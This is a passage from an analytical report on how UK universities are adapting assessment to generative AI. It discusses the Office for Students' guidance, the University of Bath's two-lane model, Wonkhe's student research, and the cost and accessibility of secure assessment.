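The Office for Students' guidance on AI doesn't oblige universities to adopt any particular policy. According to its *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), the regulator wrote the guidance because participants wanted to know how the existing conditions of registration apply to AI. Institutions must meet those conditions to stay on the regulator's register. The conditions require universities to protect the quality of courses and assessments, but they don't require any particular scale or form of AI use, according to the Office for Students' *Embracing innovation in higher education*.

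HEPI's *Verifiable judgment* calls for a stricter rule that would make an AI assessment policy, auditable by the regulator, a condition of registration. Every university would then need a policy, but the rule could also lead to more documents like those Illingworth criticises, written to satisfy an auditor.

McVitty, who edits Wonkhe, agrees that universities are responsible for their standards, but found the report's conclusions fairly obvious. She writes that most of the people in charge of teaching are trying to plan for AI without a roadmap or much money, and often against resistance from colleagues. They need guidance on how to change assessment more than calls to change it.

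Many universities seem to have started changing assessment before the regulator published its advice, since 65% of HEPI's respondents said it had changed a lot. This doesn't mean assessment had become more secure, because a student could give that answer after the introduction of either a new exam or a new declaration form.

### The University of Bath's two lanes

The University of Bath's two-lane model requires each assessment either to take place in a closed environment without AI or to assume that students will use it. *Teaching in the Open Lane* (Mason, Piwek and colleagues, 2026) calls these the closed lane and the open lane.

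A lecturer would start with what students are supposed to learn and ask whether they need to show it without AI. A nursing student, for example, may have to calculate a drug dose unaided. A test of that skill belongs in the closed lane, and the university has to supply a room, a supervisor or an examiner.

If students don't need to work unaided, the assessment goes in the open lane. The lecturer assumes that every student has ChatGPT and changes the task and marking criteria to suit. A fluent summary of the reading might have earned a 2:1 in 2021, but it now shows very little about what the student understands. The lecturer could give more marks for checking AI's claims against the sources, or for applying a theory to data the student collected.

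The table gives hypothetical examples of how familiar assessments might change.

| Existing assessment | Closed-lane version | Open-lane version |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written at home, AI banned | Essay written in a supervised room | Essay written at home with AI, and more marks for checking sources |
| Online test taken at home | The same test in a supervised computer room | Ungraded practice with AI feedback |
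| Programming project | Project followed by questions on the code in person | Harder project with AI allowed |

The model leaves no place for essays that students write at home under a ban on AI. Universities usually can't tell whether a student has obeyed such a ban, so it mostly restricts students who are willing to obey it. Detailed scales have the same weakness, including the University of Stirling's, which has five levels from prohibition to creative use of AI. A scale can help staff and students discuss what is sensible, but a lecturer can't check whether a student working at home has stayed at level two.

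The last step is to look at the whole course, because the balance between the lanes determines what a degree certifies. Ben, the hypothetical student who has ChatGPT draft his essays, gained marks overall only because coursework counted for 70% of the module. If the exam counted for 70% instead, his overall mark would fall from about 59 to 56. He would then have a reason to write his own essays, even if nobody checked them.

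Bath has had to do a lot of work to put the model into practice. Its teaching centre ran workshops for 250 academics in 2025/26, designed separately for each department. Slides from the University of Bath suggest that this is because departments face different questions, such as what ethical concerns AI raises in chemical engineering and what AI literacy means for management students. The centre also works with departments on example assessments and marking criteria. Fern (2026) describes in *Learning in the Open Lane* how 14 academics spent two days in July 2026 designing courses and assessments for students who can and will use AI.

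The Office for Students says the model has made Bath's assessments more resilient. That follows from the model's design, at least for the closed lane, but Bath has yet to show that students learn more or that marks have become more accurate. The open lane relies on everyone having a good AI tool. One postgraduate told Wonkhe that she couldn't afford £30 a month for one, so she combined the output of several free ones. If the university doesn't provide a tool, open-lane marks may partly depend on what students can afford.

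### Wonkhe's case that assessment matters more than policy

Wonkhe argues that assessment methods affect how students use AI more than any policy does. *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) compares two students from the same focus group who both used AI for assessed work. The maths student had an exam in a few months, so she felt she had to study and do her own assignment. The computing student, whose module had no exam, used AI to structure her whole assignment on "autopilot", learned little and didn't do well.

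Dickinson and Marshall call the exam an accountability moment, when students have to show what they understand without help. They think expecting one changes how students use AI well beforehand. Students who expect one ask AI to quiz them and argue with its answers, as the biomedical science student does before exams. A viva or a conversation with a tutor could have the same effect. Students in the focus groups didn't see this as an argument for more closed-book exams, which they described as tests of memory.

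Students in the survey who thought their course mainly rewarded what they produced used AI at about twice the rate of those who felt it valued their thinking, according to Wonkhe. Only 21% of all respondents thought their course mainly rewarded thinking and reasoning, and a third said they could get good grades without understanding the material deeply.

These results are consistent with Wonkhe's argument but don't prove it. The two students were taking different subjects and presumably differed in other ways. Survey respondents who rely on AI may be justifying it when they say that their course doesn't reward thinking. The focus groups consisted of student representatives, who are probably more engaged with their courses than most students.

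Wonkhe also didn't compare the effects of assessment and policy directly. To do that, researchers would need to follow students with the same assessments under different AI policies, and students with different assessments under the same policy. The full report calls assessment design the factor "most strongly associated" with whether AI supports learning, but Wonkhe's online summary makes the stronger claim that assessment design, not AI policy, "determines" it.

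The argument is still plausible, because students can ignore a policy when working alone, but they still have to take the exam. A university could check this cheaply by adding a short, supervised test to some randomly chosen sections of a coursework module and comparing how students use AI in sections with and without the test.

### Cost, accessibility and realism

Secure assessment costs more than asking students to upload a file. A 20-minute viva for each of 200 students would take about 67 hours of staff time, or 133 with two examiners. Exams need rooms and supervisors, and McVitty says universities have little money to invest. Wonkhe admits that every alternative its students proposed would be harder to run on a large scale. It says universities should design carefully for this, but doesn't say who would pay.

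Under the two-lane model, universities don't need to secure every assessment and can concentrate supervision on the knowledge and skills that a degree has to guarantee. Vivas could also replace some marking, and secure assessment could reduce the staff time universities already spend investigating suspected misconduct. Whether these savings would cover the cost depends on the course, and none of the bodies recommending secure assessment has published an estimate.

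Exams and vivas can also disadvantage students who know the material but perform badly under pressure. A mature student told Wonkhe that an interview-style assessment had distressed many people on the course. The student, who explained things better on paper than aloud, felt the result was unfair. Students with dyslexia or ADHD may lose a tool that helps them organise their thoughts. In Wonkhe's survey, 67% of disabled students felt that their grades didn't reflect what they knew, compared with 44% of other students.

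But that gap exists even though essays are currently the most common form of assessment, so keeping coursework won't remove it. Universities also have more experience adjusting exams than coursework. They can give students extra time in an exam, but the usual adjustment for coursework is a later deadline, which does little for a student who struggles to structure an essay. Several students suggested gentler forms of secure assessment, such as replacing a presentation with a one-to-one conversation, or basing marks on more than one format so that a bad day matters less. The Office for Students wants assessment to be both accessible and secure, and these suggestions are more specific about how to achieve that.

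One objection to exams without AI is that they are unrealistic, because graduates will use AI at work. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost calls such exams a poor test of students' skills. A nursing student made a similar point about teamwork to Wonkhe, asking why universities isolate students for exams when nurses always have a team around them.

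Realistic assessments can't always show whether the student or AI did the thinking. To tell an employer whether a graduate can spot a mistake in AI's analysis, a university has to find out what the graduate knows without AI. A creative technology student argued that learning a skill from the ground up makes it easier to catch AI's errors later. HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) expects universities to offer both AI-free and AI-supported assessment as normal practice, which would let them test students' basic skills separately from their use of those skills with AI.

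Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework or going back to traditional exams. If an essay becomes formative, meaning that students write it mainly for practice and feedback and it no longer counts towards the degree, they have less reason to let AI write it, but those short of time may not write it at all. Lecturers could address this by asking about the essay in a later viva, since students who had written it would be better prepared.
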